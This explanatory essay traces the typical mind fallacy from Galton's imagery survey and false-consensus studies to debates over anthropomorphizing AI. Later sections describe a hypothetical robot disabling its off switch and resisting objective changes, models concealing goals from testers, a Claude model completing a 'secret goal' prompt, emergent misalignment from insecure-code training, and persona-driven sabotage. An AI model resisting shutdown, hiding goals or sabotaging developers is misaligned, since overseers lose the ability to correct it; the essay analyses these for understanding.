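# The typical mind fallacy and anthropomorphizing AI systems

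## What is the typical mind fallacy, and how common is it?

The typical mind fallacy is the assumption that other people's minds work the same way as one's own. For example, a person who thinks in pictures assumes that everyone does, or a person who can sleep through a party next door supposes that the neighbour who complains is making a fuss. The name comes from David Berman, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin. His former student, the blogger Scott Alexander, brought it to a wide readership with *Generalizing From One Example*, which he posted under the pen name Yvain in April 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning. Psychologists had by then been measuring a closely related tendency for decades, and they disagreed about how much of it was an error.

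Berman described the mistake to The Irish Times, in *Is your 'true self' a kind of ghost?*, as "supposing that all human minds are the same". His interest began with a university teacher who could not form mental images. He came to think that philosophers who separate mind from body and those who do not are born with different experiences of the self, and that each camp believes everyone shares its own. William James had already criticized this kind of assumption in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), complaining that philosophers had until recently supposed "a typical human mind which all individual minds were like". James thought a mass of new evidence about mental imagery had discredited that view, above all a survey that Francis Galton had published ten years earlier. Alexander's post opens with the same survey.

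### Galton's breakfast table

In *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880), Galton asked people to think of their breakfast table as they had sat down to it that morning and to describe how clear the picture was, whether all the objects were sharp at once, and whether they had their natural colours. He started with scientific friends, expecting accurate answers, but most protested that they had no idea what he was talking about. One replied that the questions rested on "some initial fallacy" and that he could speak of a mental image only as a figure of speech. In general society, however, men, women and children told Galton that they habitually saw such pictures in full colour. When he pretended not to believe them, they were as surprised as he would have been by a blind man who doubted the reality of sight.

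People who had no mental images had assumed that any talk of seeing them was metaphorical, while people who did have them had assumed that everyone did. Galton admitted that he too had believed everybody understood the words for mental imagery as he did.

He then ranked written replies from 100 men by vividness. The most vivid was "Brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". The man in fiftieth place pictured his table at perhaps half to two-thirds of its real brightness. The last man wrote that his powers were zero and that he recollected the table but did not see it.

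Alexander reported that Galton had found that about 5% of people had perfect eidetic imagery (images as clear as actual sight) and 3% had no images at all. Neither figure appears in Galton's 1880 memoir, and its data could not have supported them. Galton warned that the 100 men were not a fair sample. At least half were distinguished in science or other intellectual work, and some men who could not form mental images had not bothered to reply. Four of the 100 (numbers 95, 96, 98 and 100) denied outright that they could call up images at will. Galton's better sample was 172 boys at Charterhouse, where the science master collected answers from everyone in his classes. Even the faintest reply there described a very dim image rather than none.

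*Having the Foggiest Idea*, an article in the Journal of NeuroPhilosophy, credits Galton with the first description of what is now called aphantasia, the inability to form voluntary mental images. The Irish Times gives a rough figure of 2% for its frequency. At that rate, we would expect three or four of the Charterhouse boys to have had it. Alexander's 3% is therefore plausible, though it did not come from the 1880 survey. His 5% for eidetic imagery is harder to defend.

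Galton's other famous claim, that scientists as a class have feeble powers of visualising, has held up less well. He had "no doubt whatever" about it, and generations of psychologists repeated it, but others have since challenged it, as Alexander mentioned in a footnote. Galton's own text also gives reasons for caution. He never stated how many scientists he first approached, and he soon found exceptions when he went back to them. The man in fiftieth place was a physiologist, and an eminent mineralogist told Galton that he could see all the faces of a crystal at once.

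A deeper difficulty is that all of this evidence is self-reported. Number 89 on Galton's list called his images dim and indistinct, then mentioned split herrings, broiled chickens and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers. Another man with much the same experience might have called it fairly clear. Nigel Thomas (1989), in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation*, cautioned that anyone who explains disputes about imagery by differences between the disputants' minds is already taking a questionable position. Berman took that position much further. According to Alexander, he suggested that philosophers who deny the existence of conscious experience may simply have little of it themselves. Nobody can check that, and these philosophers' arguments deserve an answer whatever their inner lives are like.

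### From imagery to temperament

Alexander extended the idea from the structure of minds to personality, and called this version the "typical psyche" fallacy. He could not sleep, study or concentrate when there was noise. Whenever he asked his noisy housemate to be quieter, she told him that he was oversensitive and should mellow out. She was very neat and kept shouting at him for leaving things out of place, and he told her that she should mellow out and that nobody could even see the dust on the dresser.

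The example shows why people who make this mistake do not notice it. The housemate knew from experience that noise is bearable, so she took his complaint for a quirk, and he dismissed her complaint about dust for the same reason. Each could fully explain the other's behaviour without feeling that they were guessing. Alexander suggested that people predict one another by running something like an emulation. They ask how they would react, adjust for known differences, and expect the other person to do the same. The method fails when there is a difference they do not know about, because they cannot adjust for it.

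Outside evidence corrected him when he became a schoolteacher. He had hated the standard teaching methods as a pupil, though he knew that a good deal of data supported them. He tried the creative lessons that he would have loved instead, and they failed. Methods close to the ones he had hated worked. Until then, he had blamed his own teachers' methods on incompetence.

Alexander then moved from personality to social circles. A survey had found that about two-thirds of high-school students had cheated on tests and about one-third had shoplifted. He and everyone he knew were shocked, because none of them had done either or knew anyone who had. He spent an afternoon looking for a flaw in the survey and found none. The post also reached readers outside LessWrong. In 2012 the economist Bryan Caplan recommended it on the blog Econlib as the best statement of his own rule of thumb that people differ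 more than one thinks.

The post's weakest passage is about courtship. Writers on seduction, known as pick-up artists, claimed that women prefer men who treat them badly, or want men to deceive them. The women Alexander knew called this nonsense. He sided with the seduction writers because they had put a lot of work into their methods and reported success, and he concluded that the women were generalising from themselves. He discounted the women as an unrepresentative sample because they were well educated and inclined to discuss psychology with shy men. But he didn't apply that standard to the seduction writers, who were no better a sample, had an interest in the answer, and were counting their own successes. Unlike his classroom example, which drew on data and pupils he had observed, this one rested on two sets of anecdotes, and he used the fallacy to dismiss one of them. Anyone can use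 it this way to dismiss a person who speaks from experience. Alexander conceded that the post grew less rigorous as it went on.

### The sandwich board

Anecdotes cannot show how common the mistake is. The nearest thing to a measurement is the false consensus effect, the finding that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), by Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House, named the effect and provided its best-known demonstration.

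Researchers asked 80 Stanford undergraduates, who had come for a study of "communication techniques", to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students who refused would still get their course credit. Each student decided privately and then estimated what share of students would agree. The 48 who agreed to wear the board estimated 62% on average, and the 32 who refused estimated 33%. When 104 other students only read about the request and imagined their answer, those who said they would agree estimated 61% on average, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30%.

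Ross and colleagues also had the 80 students judge the character of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the personality of the one who agreed than about the one who refused. Students who had agreed found the two about equally revealing. The housemate's reaction follows the same pattern, in which behaviour like one's own seems a normal response to the situation and other behaviour seems to reveal someone's character.

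The effect is broad. In another of their studies, students classified themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of the items, students who put themselves in a category thought it was more common than other students did, though the difference was often small. Shy students thought 46% of students were shy, while the others thought 36%. The effect was strongest for political expectations and close to zero for everyday activities such as playing tennis. In a later example on the research blog Data Colada, people who had bought laundry detergent guessed that 69% of others had too, while people who had not bought any guessed 29%. The true figure was 42%.

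These are estimates of choices and traits, and a student who overestimates how many others would wear a sandwich board may have no view about how their minds work. The false consensus effect is evidence for the typical mind fallacy only to the extent that both come from using oneself as a model for other people.

### One's own case as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued from 1989 on that the standard demonstration does not prove that people are making a mistake. *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999) compares the students to two people guessing the proportion of blue chips in a bag, one of whom has drawn a blue chip and the other a red one. Their guesses ought to differ. If one chip should make no difference, then neither should the next, and even a sample of 100,000 should teach nobody anything. A person's own choice is likewise a sample of one. One possible objection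 is that people do not draw themselves at random. Dawes replied by asking why a student's own decision should tell that student any less about Stanford students than the previous participant's decision would.

He also had data from students in Oregon, who guessed how most students at Berkeley had answered a personality questionnaire. Their guesses were quite accurate where they expected the Berkeley students to agree with their own answers, but not accurate where they expected disagreement.

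A small calculation shows how far the argument applies. Suppose a woman who forms no mental images and a man who does each estimate what share of people lack them. Before looking at any evidence, both regard every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After observing n people, k of whom lack mental images, each should estimate the share at (k + 1)/(n + 2). At first, each has observed only themselves, so n is 1, and k is 1 for her and 0 for him. Both then hear from the same 20 other people, 2 of whom lack images, which raises n to 21 and k to 3 for her and 2 for him.

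| Author's calculation | Knowing only oneself | After hearing from 20 others, 2 with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the trait | 2/3 (67%) | 4/23 (17%) |
| Person without it | 1/3 (33%) | 3/23 (13%) |
| Gap | 33 points | 4 points |

The left-hand column is close to the 62% and 33% found in the sandwich-board study. Students who knew only their own decision could have reached those figures by sound reasoning. The right-hand column provides the test for a real bias, because the gap should nearly vanish once people who reason soundly learn how others answered.

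Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement ran that test in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994). They described the sandwich-board request to 222 students and asked them to estimate how many people had agreed to it. The students first estimated with no further information, then again after reading that 1, then 3, then 20 randomly met participants had all agreed. Students who would have worn the board themselves initially gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. After 20 unanimous reports, the gap was still 14.89 points, though Krueger and Clement put the justified gap at 4.55.

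Starting with firmer expectations than a uniform prior allows would not justify how slowly the students changed their estimates. Firm expectations would have made their own single case count for little as well, and a prior that fits the opening gap of 20 points still predicts a gap of about 4 points after 20 more cases (author's calculation). The students treated their own decision as a special kind of evidence and gave too little weight to everyone else's. After 20 agreements out of 20, the two groups' estimates stood at about 67% and 52%, while the formula gives roughly 95%.

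Neither warnings nor feedback, alone or together, reduced the bias in another of the experiments, in which 122 students estimated how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. Some first read an explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both. Depending on the group, between 67% and 90% of students overestimated agreement more on statements they accepted than on statements they rejected. These figures are the closest available estimate of how many people show the bias, but they are probably somewhat high. Krueger and Clement had left out statements with very high or very low agreement, so a student who initially considered every percentage equally likely would have shown a slight bias even with sound reasoning.

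In a third experiment, students learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a single question. They expected that person to overestimate how many people gave the same answer. But they didn't see the same bias in themselves, and when they revised their own estimates, they still gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the stranger's.

Dawes agreed in 1999 that there is a "truly false consensus", in which people give their own response too much weight, particularly against another person's. His only objection was that the classic definition was flawed. On that reading, Galton's scientists could reasonably guess, before asking anyone, that most people lacked mental images. Their mistake was to dismiss other people's reports of mental images as figures of speech.

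Both the formula and Dawes's defence assume that a person's own mind is a random draw from the population they are judging. This is reasonable for a Stanford student guessing about Stanford students, but much less so for readers of LessWrong, whom Alexander described as extreme outliers on nearly every psychological test. People do seem to have some sense of the assumption's limits. In earlier work that Krueger and Clement cite, students projected too much onto people in general and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex.

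Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human, such as an AI system. It is an error only where the trait is absent. LessWrong's *Typical Mind Fallacy* page lists an August 2008 essay on anthropomorphism by Eliezer Yudkowsky alongside Alexander's post. Today's AI assistants and agents run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, that learns to predict text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human writing. In post-training, its developers train it further to behave as an assistant or agent.

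## Is it the same mistake to expect an AI to think like a person?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned people not to expect human psychology in machines well before Alexander wrote about his housemate. He analysed how machine minds were likely to differ from human ones in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and a Korean translation of his book chapter on AI and global risk dates the draft to August 2006. His main blog posts on anthropomorphism followed in the summer of 2008. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* appeared on 4 August, eight months before Alexander's *Generalizing From One Example*. LessWrong, which did not exist yet, later filed Yudkowsky's essay under the typical mind fallacy.

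### How a brain predicts something that is not a brain

People predict what a friend will do through something like the emulation that Alexander described, because they can't calculate how the friend's neurons will fire. Yudkowsky compares this to putting the situation into a black box and reading off an answer without knowing how the box produced it. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Read the Sequences), he defines the core fallacy of anthropomorphism as expecting the black box to predict something whose causal structure is very different from a human brain's.

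The error is hard to notice because brains save effort by not generating options that their owners would rank very low. If a tribe knows that food will soon run short, someone might propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over. Nobody proposes that everyone hop on one leg, or that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat the neighbours' daughters. But natural selection can favour options that people would rank very low. Genes for breeding freely and eating other animals' young would quickly replace genes for restraint. A person who asks what evolution will do therefore never even considers the most likely result.

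In Yudkowsky's experience, pointing out the mistake rarely helps. When people hear that an AI will not necessarily work as they do, they defend their conclusion by coming up with a reason why any AI would have to reason their way. He calls this optimism because their prediction began as the outcome they preferred. The typical mind fallacy does not require such a preference. Alexander's housemate wasn't hoping for anything when she assumed that noise could not bother him much.

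### Foxes, rabbits and flour beetles

Yudkowsky's main example comes from biology, and he had already described it at length in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and other biologists believed that predators hold back from breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. But a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs than one that doesn't. The biologists answered with group selection. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, they argued, the groups that breed freely will eat all their rabbits and starve, and foxes from the restrained groups will move into the empty territory.

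This is possible, but only under demanding conditions, because the rabbits that one fox spares will feed the cubs of foxes that spare none. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between an animal and a randomly chosen neighbour. If holding back costs a fox one cub and lets its neighbours raise four more, those neighbours must on average be more closely related to it than half-siblings, whose relatedness is 1/4 (author's calculation). Yudkowsky also cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones and altruism cost an individual only 3% of its fitness. Even then, altruists merely coexisted with selfish animals. Selfishness took over completely when the groups had 50 members, or when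 the cost rose to 6%. Observation did more than the mathematics to settle the dispute, since real predators don't hold back and their populations crash all the time. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, group selection later made a partial comeback in a very different form.

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the extreme conditions artificially. He kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly founded new groups from the smallest ones or, in another set of populations, from the largest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds the groups averaged 20 beetles where he had favoured small groups and 178 where he had favoured large ones. According to Yudkowsky, the adults in the small groups evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to restrain their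 breeding. He adds that "of course" this is what such selection would produce.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked the paper that Yudkowsky cites and did not find this result. In a footnote to *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), he reports that the beetles from small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae on average than the control beetles, and that he saw nothing about female larvae. But Wade explained in the paper that his small-group populations had responded in different ways. Cannibalism rose in some, while in others the beetles took longer to develop or were less fertile. Goldsby and colleagues also report more cannibalism where small groups were favoured.

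So cannibalism was one of several outcomes. Another was lower fertility, which is close to what the group selectionists had imagined. Yudkowsky's "of course" is wrong, and the detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake. His more modest point still holds. Groups became small in several ways, some of them ugly, and biologists who asked what a sensible planner would do had thought of only the pleasant one.

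In the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, J Thomas objected that humans short of resources had enslaved their neighbours, made them work to feed the masters' children, and kept them from having children. He guessed that Yudkowsky had overlooked this because he was a good man who supposed that whole populations would look for what was fair to everyone, and concluded that Yudkowsky had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that such things would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the group selectionists, not that no human would think of them. He added that anthropomorphism can just as easily be "1st-World-o-morphism and usually is".

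That reply comes very close to the typical mind fallacy. People predict a machine's behaviour by using themselves as the model, with their own upbringing and manners, rather than humanity in general. In that sense it is the same mistake, but it is less excusable with a machine. Dawes's defence of students who guess from their own case doesn't apply here, because a person is not a sample from the population of AI systems.

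### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (June 2008), Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a large sphere, with every human inside one tiny dot. Humans are alike because they belong to a single sexually reproducing species and so share a brain architecture. LessWrong's *Mind design space* gives examples of what this lets us assume about a complete stranger, such as ordinary emotions, the standard senses and a language. Nothing similar ties AI systems together, and Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

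He supports this by noting that a trillion bits can specify about 2 to the trillionth power minds. Any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* illustrates the error with old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suggests that the artist treated her attractiveness as a fact about her and never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive.

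Phil Goetz, a commenter on the June post, accepted that the space is very large but rejected the petunia comparison. Yudkowsky had based it on a molecular machine that plants and animals share, and Goetz replied that shared building blocks do not make two things alike. He argued that by Yudkowsky's reasoning, *Hamlet* would have more in common with an English restaurant menu than with a foreign play, because the menu also contains the word "the".

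A bigger problem is that we can't infer which minds people will build from the number of possible minds. There are about 10<sup>143</sup> ways to fill a line of 100 characters with letters and spaces (author's calculation), and nearly all of them are gibberish. That doesn't mean the next line of a newspaper will be gibberish, because journalists don't choose characters at random, just as developers don't choose minds at random. Under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay, another commenter drew this distinction, asking about the much smaller set of AI systems that people could discover or invent in the near future.

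The count therefore refutes the argument that an AI must be kind, or must be cruel, merely because it is intelligent, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular system will be either. Yudkowsky's essay suggests that we could estimate this by working out what a mind does as a result of its particular makeup. For today's systems, that means looking at how developers train them.

Yudkowsky has since applied the rule to arguments on his own side. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is an online supplement to the 2025 book in which he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It rejects the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity out of resentment at working without pay, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry behind human vengefulness. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the opposite error, "mechanomorphism", which is assuming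 that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov called it ridiculous that a computer might beat him, because he thought winning took intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in a way that he found "wonderful and extremely human". Kasparov had assumed that inspired chess could only be played his way, but Deep Blue had found the move by searching through enormous numbers of positions. It beat him in a match a year later.

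### Who is projecting?

Critics of AI risk make the same accusation against people who warn of it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans want to survive and dominate because they evolved by natural selection, and that AI systems did not. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) attributes to LeCun a passage saying that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

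Yudkowsky could accept most of this, since it is his own argument about evolved motives with a hopeful conclusion instead of a grim one. But an AI that lacks one human reason for seeking power may still have other reasons. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarizes it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

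Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 99 points if it leaves its off switch alone and 100 if it first disables the switch, assuming that doing so loses it no points (author's calculation). A robot that plans to maximise its points will therefore disable the switch, even though the calculation includes no fear of death or wish to be in charge.

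The thesis also covers only systems that pursue a goal and plan ahead; Yudkowsky's own advice would rule out a claim about all minds. It doesn't imply that such systems would be allies. In the comments on *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only cheesecake would both want to survive and to capture every resource in the universe, and that each would prefer the other dead.

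In a public Facebook exchange in October 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that a competent one would keep a way to add new terms when unexpected bad behaviour appeared. He is right about the example above, since a penalty of more than 1 point for touching the switch makes the robot leave it alone. But it is hard to write penalties for every route to the same end, including routes nobody has thought of. Adding terms later is also a problem, because a robot that judges its options by its present objective will expect to score worse by that objective once someone has changed it, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

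The two sides agree more than the accusations of projection suggest. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes Omohundro as expecting a strong drive toward self-preservation in AI systems "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". LeCun expects engineers to construct them otherwise. In August 2025 he again proposed building AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails that include submission to humans. Whether this will work is an engineering question, and neither side can settle it by diagnosing the other's psychology.

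### Dogs and wolves

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputed Zador and LeCun's assumption that natural selection plays no part in making AI systems. Under a standard definition by the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three conditions because models vary, companies keep the successful ones and drop the rest, and new versions inherit features from old ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expected competition between companies and between countries to produce selfish AI.

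The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet most breeds are meek because breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. People likewise decided which GPT models to develop and release; GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations.

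Commercial competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. But they reply that breeders bred animals successfully for centuries without knowing what a gene was. They also warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since an army could select for lethal machines, just as some breeders selected dogs for fighting.

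Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI development to breeding has a weakness. In a passage they quote, Darwin wrote that a human breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers likewise reward the behaviour they can observe, and a system that had worked out what its testers wanted could behave well just for the test. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because a system would hide its motives only if it were already selfish. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, the argument is not circular, because a system with any goal that its developers would remove has a reason to conceal that goal, whether or not it cares about itself. Boudry and Friederich set the thesis aside as outside the scope of their paper, so their case against Hendrycks does not refute it. Boudry does doubt the thesis, because he thinks that talk of an AI's "goals"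 is misleading and that a very intelligent system might have no aims at all and sit idle.

They do agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, with variations, and to compete for computing time and money, they would have "gone feral", and natural selection could favour the ones that resisted being switched off. Domestication has limits even without such competition. Boudry notes that dogs still bite and resist going to the vet, because breeders have never quite removed the traits dogs inherited from wolves. An AI has no wild ancestors, but a language model learns from people, who have a survival instinct and often write about it.

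## Are language models human-like because they learned from human text?

A language model can resemble people in its behaviour, in its internal representations (the patterns of activity that stand for concepts), or in its motives. Resemblance in one of these doesn't guarantee resemblance in the others. A con man behaves like a friend without a friend's motives, and a calculator gets the same answers as a schoolchild by a different method. Models plainly write like people, since pre-training rewards them for predicting what people write, but it is much less clear what this implies about their representations and motives.

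### The actress and the shoggoth

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that learning from human text does not make a model think like a human. He pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. As an example, he imagined a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts each line from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it, which is far harder when the numbers are large.

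Yudkowsky made the same point about mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors can reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. He concluded that it would be surprising if GPT models (OpenAI's family of language models) ended up thinking as humans do, because their training task is both different from being a human and harder. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic noted that only the difference, not the difficulty, is relevant to how a model thinks.

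This argument is sound as a claim about internal processes. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a LessWrong post from the following month, illustrates it with a simple example. A computer can find out what a short program will print by running it, and a programmer can work out the same answer without executing machine code.

Comparing a model to an actress is less useful for understanding its motives. An actress has wishes that her character doesn't share, so the comparison suggests that a model has wishes of its own. The evidence about prime numbers and foreseeable errors doesn't show that it does.

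In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist says that predicting nice people doesn't make a model nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. The optimist replies that researchers have looked inside networks trained to predict the answers to clock arithmetic and confirmed that they learn to do the arithmetic. The optimist also expects a hidden motive to show up in behaviour under some conditions. The pessimist answers that it might not, because a con man may repay $5 only because he hopes to borrow more. That is a fair warning about a system that plans ahead and knows when people are watching. But it also means that good behaviour can never count against the suspicion of a hidden motive, so useful evidence has to come from inside the model or from how its training generalises.

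The popular image of an alien behind a friendly face is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster with eyes and tentacles from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* traces its use for AI to a Twitter user called Tetraspace. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Tetraspace posted a meme expressing the view that this training made the model more pleasant to use but only masked its alien nature.

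Scott Alexander discussed the shoggoth image on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that ChatGPT plays a helpful assistant just as it would play Darth Vader if its developers rewarded that. In his version, there is nobody behind the mask with plans of their own. He thought that a pure text predictor has a "goal" only in the sense that physics has the goal of making things happen according to physical law, and that the danger lay in the characters it might simulate. People who use the shoggoth image may therefore disagree about whether the shoggoth wants anything.

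Alexander then applied the image to humans. He suggested that a baby's brain also begins by predicting its surroundings, and that parents' rewards and punishments then shape it into a character who pleases others, in his case "Scott".

### The argument from human data

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared an AI's plans to random draws from the space of all possible plans, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that brains and artificial networks are essentially alike, disagreed in the comments that April. He wrote that language models and human brains "learn from basically the same data with similar training objectives". Because both learn by predicting what comes next, he expected them to arrive at similar internal models of the world. He called language models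 "extremely human, not alien at all". In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he rejected the idea that building an AI is like picking at random from the vast space of possible minds.

Another commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that the same argument would apply to a Solomonoff inductor, which nobody would expect to think like a person. A Solomonoff inductor is a theoretical ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It could learn from the same data as a person, also by predicting what comes next. Cannell replied that such a predictor would recreate actual human minds inside its model of the world. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the predictor could contain simulated people without those people choosing the plans.

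Cannell conceded the point about motives. He wrote that two ideal predictors with identical models of the world could pursue different rewards and end up killing each other, and that he had never claimed human-like representations were enough to make an AI safe. But he thought text passes on some human values along with human concepts, because people's writing is full of plans and value judgements. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had also criticised Bensinger's post, was more cautious. He saw evidence on both sides, but thought it slightly or moderately favoured the view that brains and artificial networks come to learn in similar ways.

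The comparison also ignores how much data people and models learn from. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calls language models by far the most human-like AI software yet, but treats it as a puzzle that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data.

Researchers can measure whether the representations are alike. The magazine Foom reported on a preprint that compared signals in language models with signals in the brain's language network. The match was closest relatively early in training, and further training made the models more capable but no closer to that network. The preprint's first author, Badr AlKhamissi of the Swiss university EPFL, told Foom that models' similarity to the brain is probably still increasing, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it." Even if the signals correlate, the two systems may compute things differently.

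A language model can calculate an answer in one way and describe a different, more human method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had learned to give this kind of explanation from ones that people wrote, while its way of calculating had developed separately, during training that rewarded only the right answer.

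### The model and its character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, offer a way to accept much of both views. They argue that a network that learns to predict novels, speeches and online quarrels has to keep track of what the people in them believe and want, and so learns to simulate many personas. Post-training then refines one of these, "the Assistant", the character users talk to. The model is like an author, and the Assistant is like a person in the author's story. The model itself may be nothing like a human, but the Assistant can still have human-like traits because the model built it from human material. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Murray Shanahan, who describes chatbots as playing roles.

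Marks and colleagues think that a model could still portray the kind of resentful machine that Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed. People who believe they have been mistreated often feel resentment, so the model could portray the Assistant as resentful if the character seemed to believe that people had mistreated it. An Assistant acting on a portrayed grudge could sabotage its developer as effectively as one with a real grudge.

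Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues give is behaviour that no developer would have wanted to train. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave it that goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably completed the phrase with a goal that would suit an AI character.

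The most informative evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then also expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious. When the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the same training does not make the model broadly malicious, because a helpful programmer would also write insecure code on request.

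Bayes' rule shows why the request matters so much. Suppose that a model initially gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. Suppose also that an honest programmer would insert an unrequested security hole once in 1,000 tasks and a malicious one in half of them. A single example then raises the probability of malice to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

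If the user asked for the hole and both characters would comply equally often, the probability stays at 1% (author's calculation, with invented figures). Marks and colleagues think treating all post-training as this kind of updating is somewhat too strong, but the calculation illustrates why nearly identical code can have such different effects.

Studies of models' internals support this explanation. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that largely controls this sort of broad misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas. It exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may overstate the support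 for their theory, because researchers may find it easier to interpret representations carried over from pre-training than ones the model learned afterwards.

### Is anything behind the character?

If the Assistant character explained everything an AI system does, making the system safe would only require giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues do not know whether it does, and they describe a range of possibilities. On the shoggoth view, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. On the operating-system view, the model has no goals and simulates the Assistant much as the laws of physics govern people. On the router view, which lies between these two, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which character the model plays, and the selection can serve a purpose that none of the characters has.

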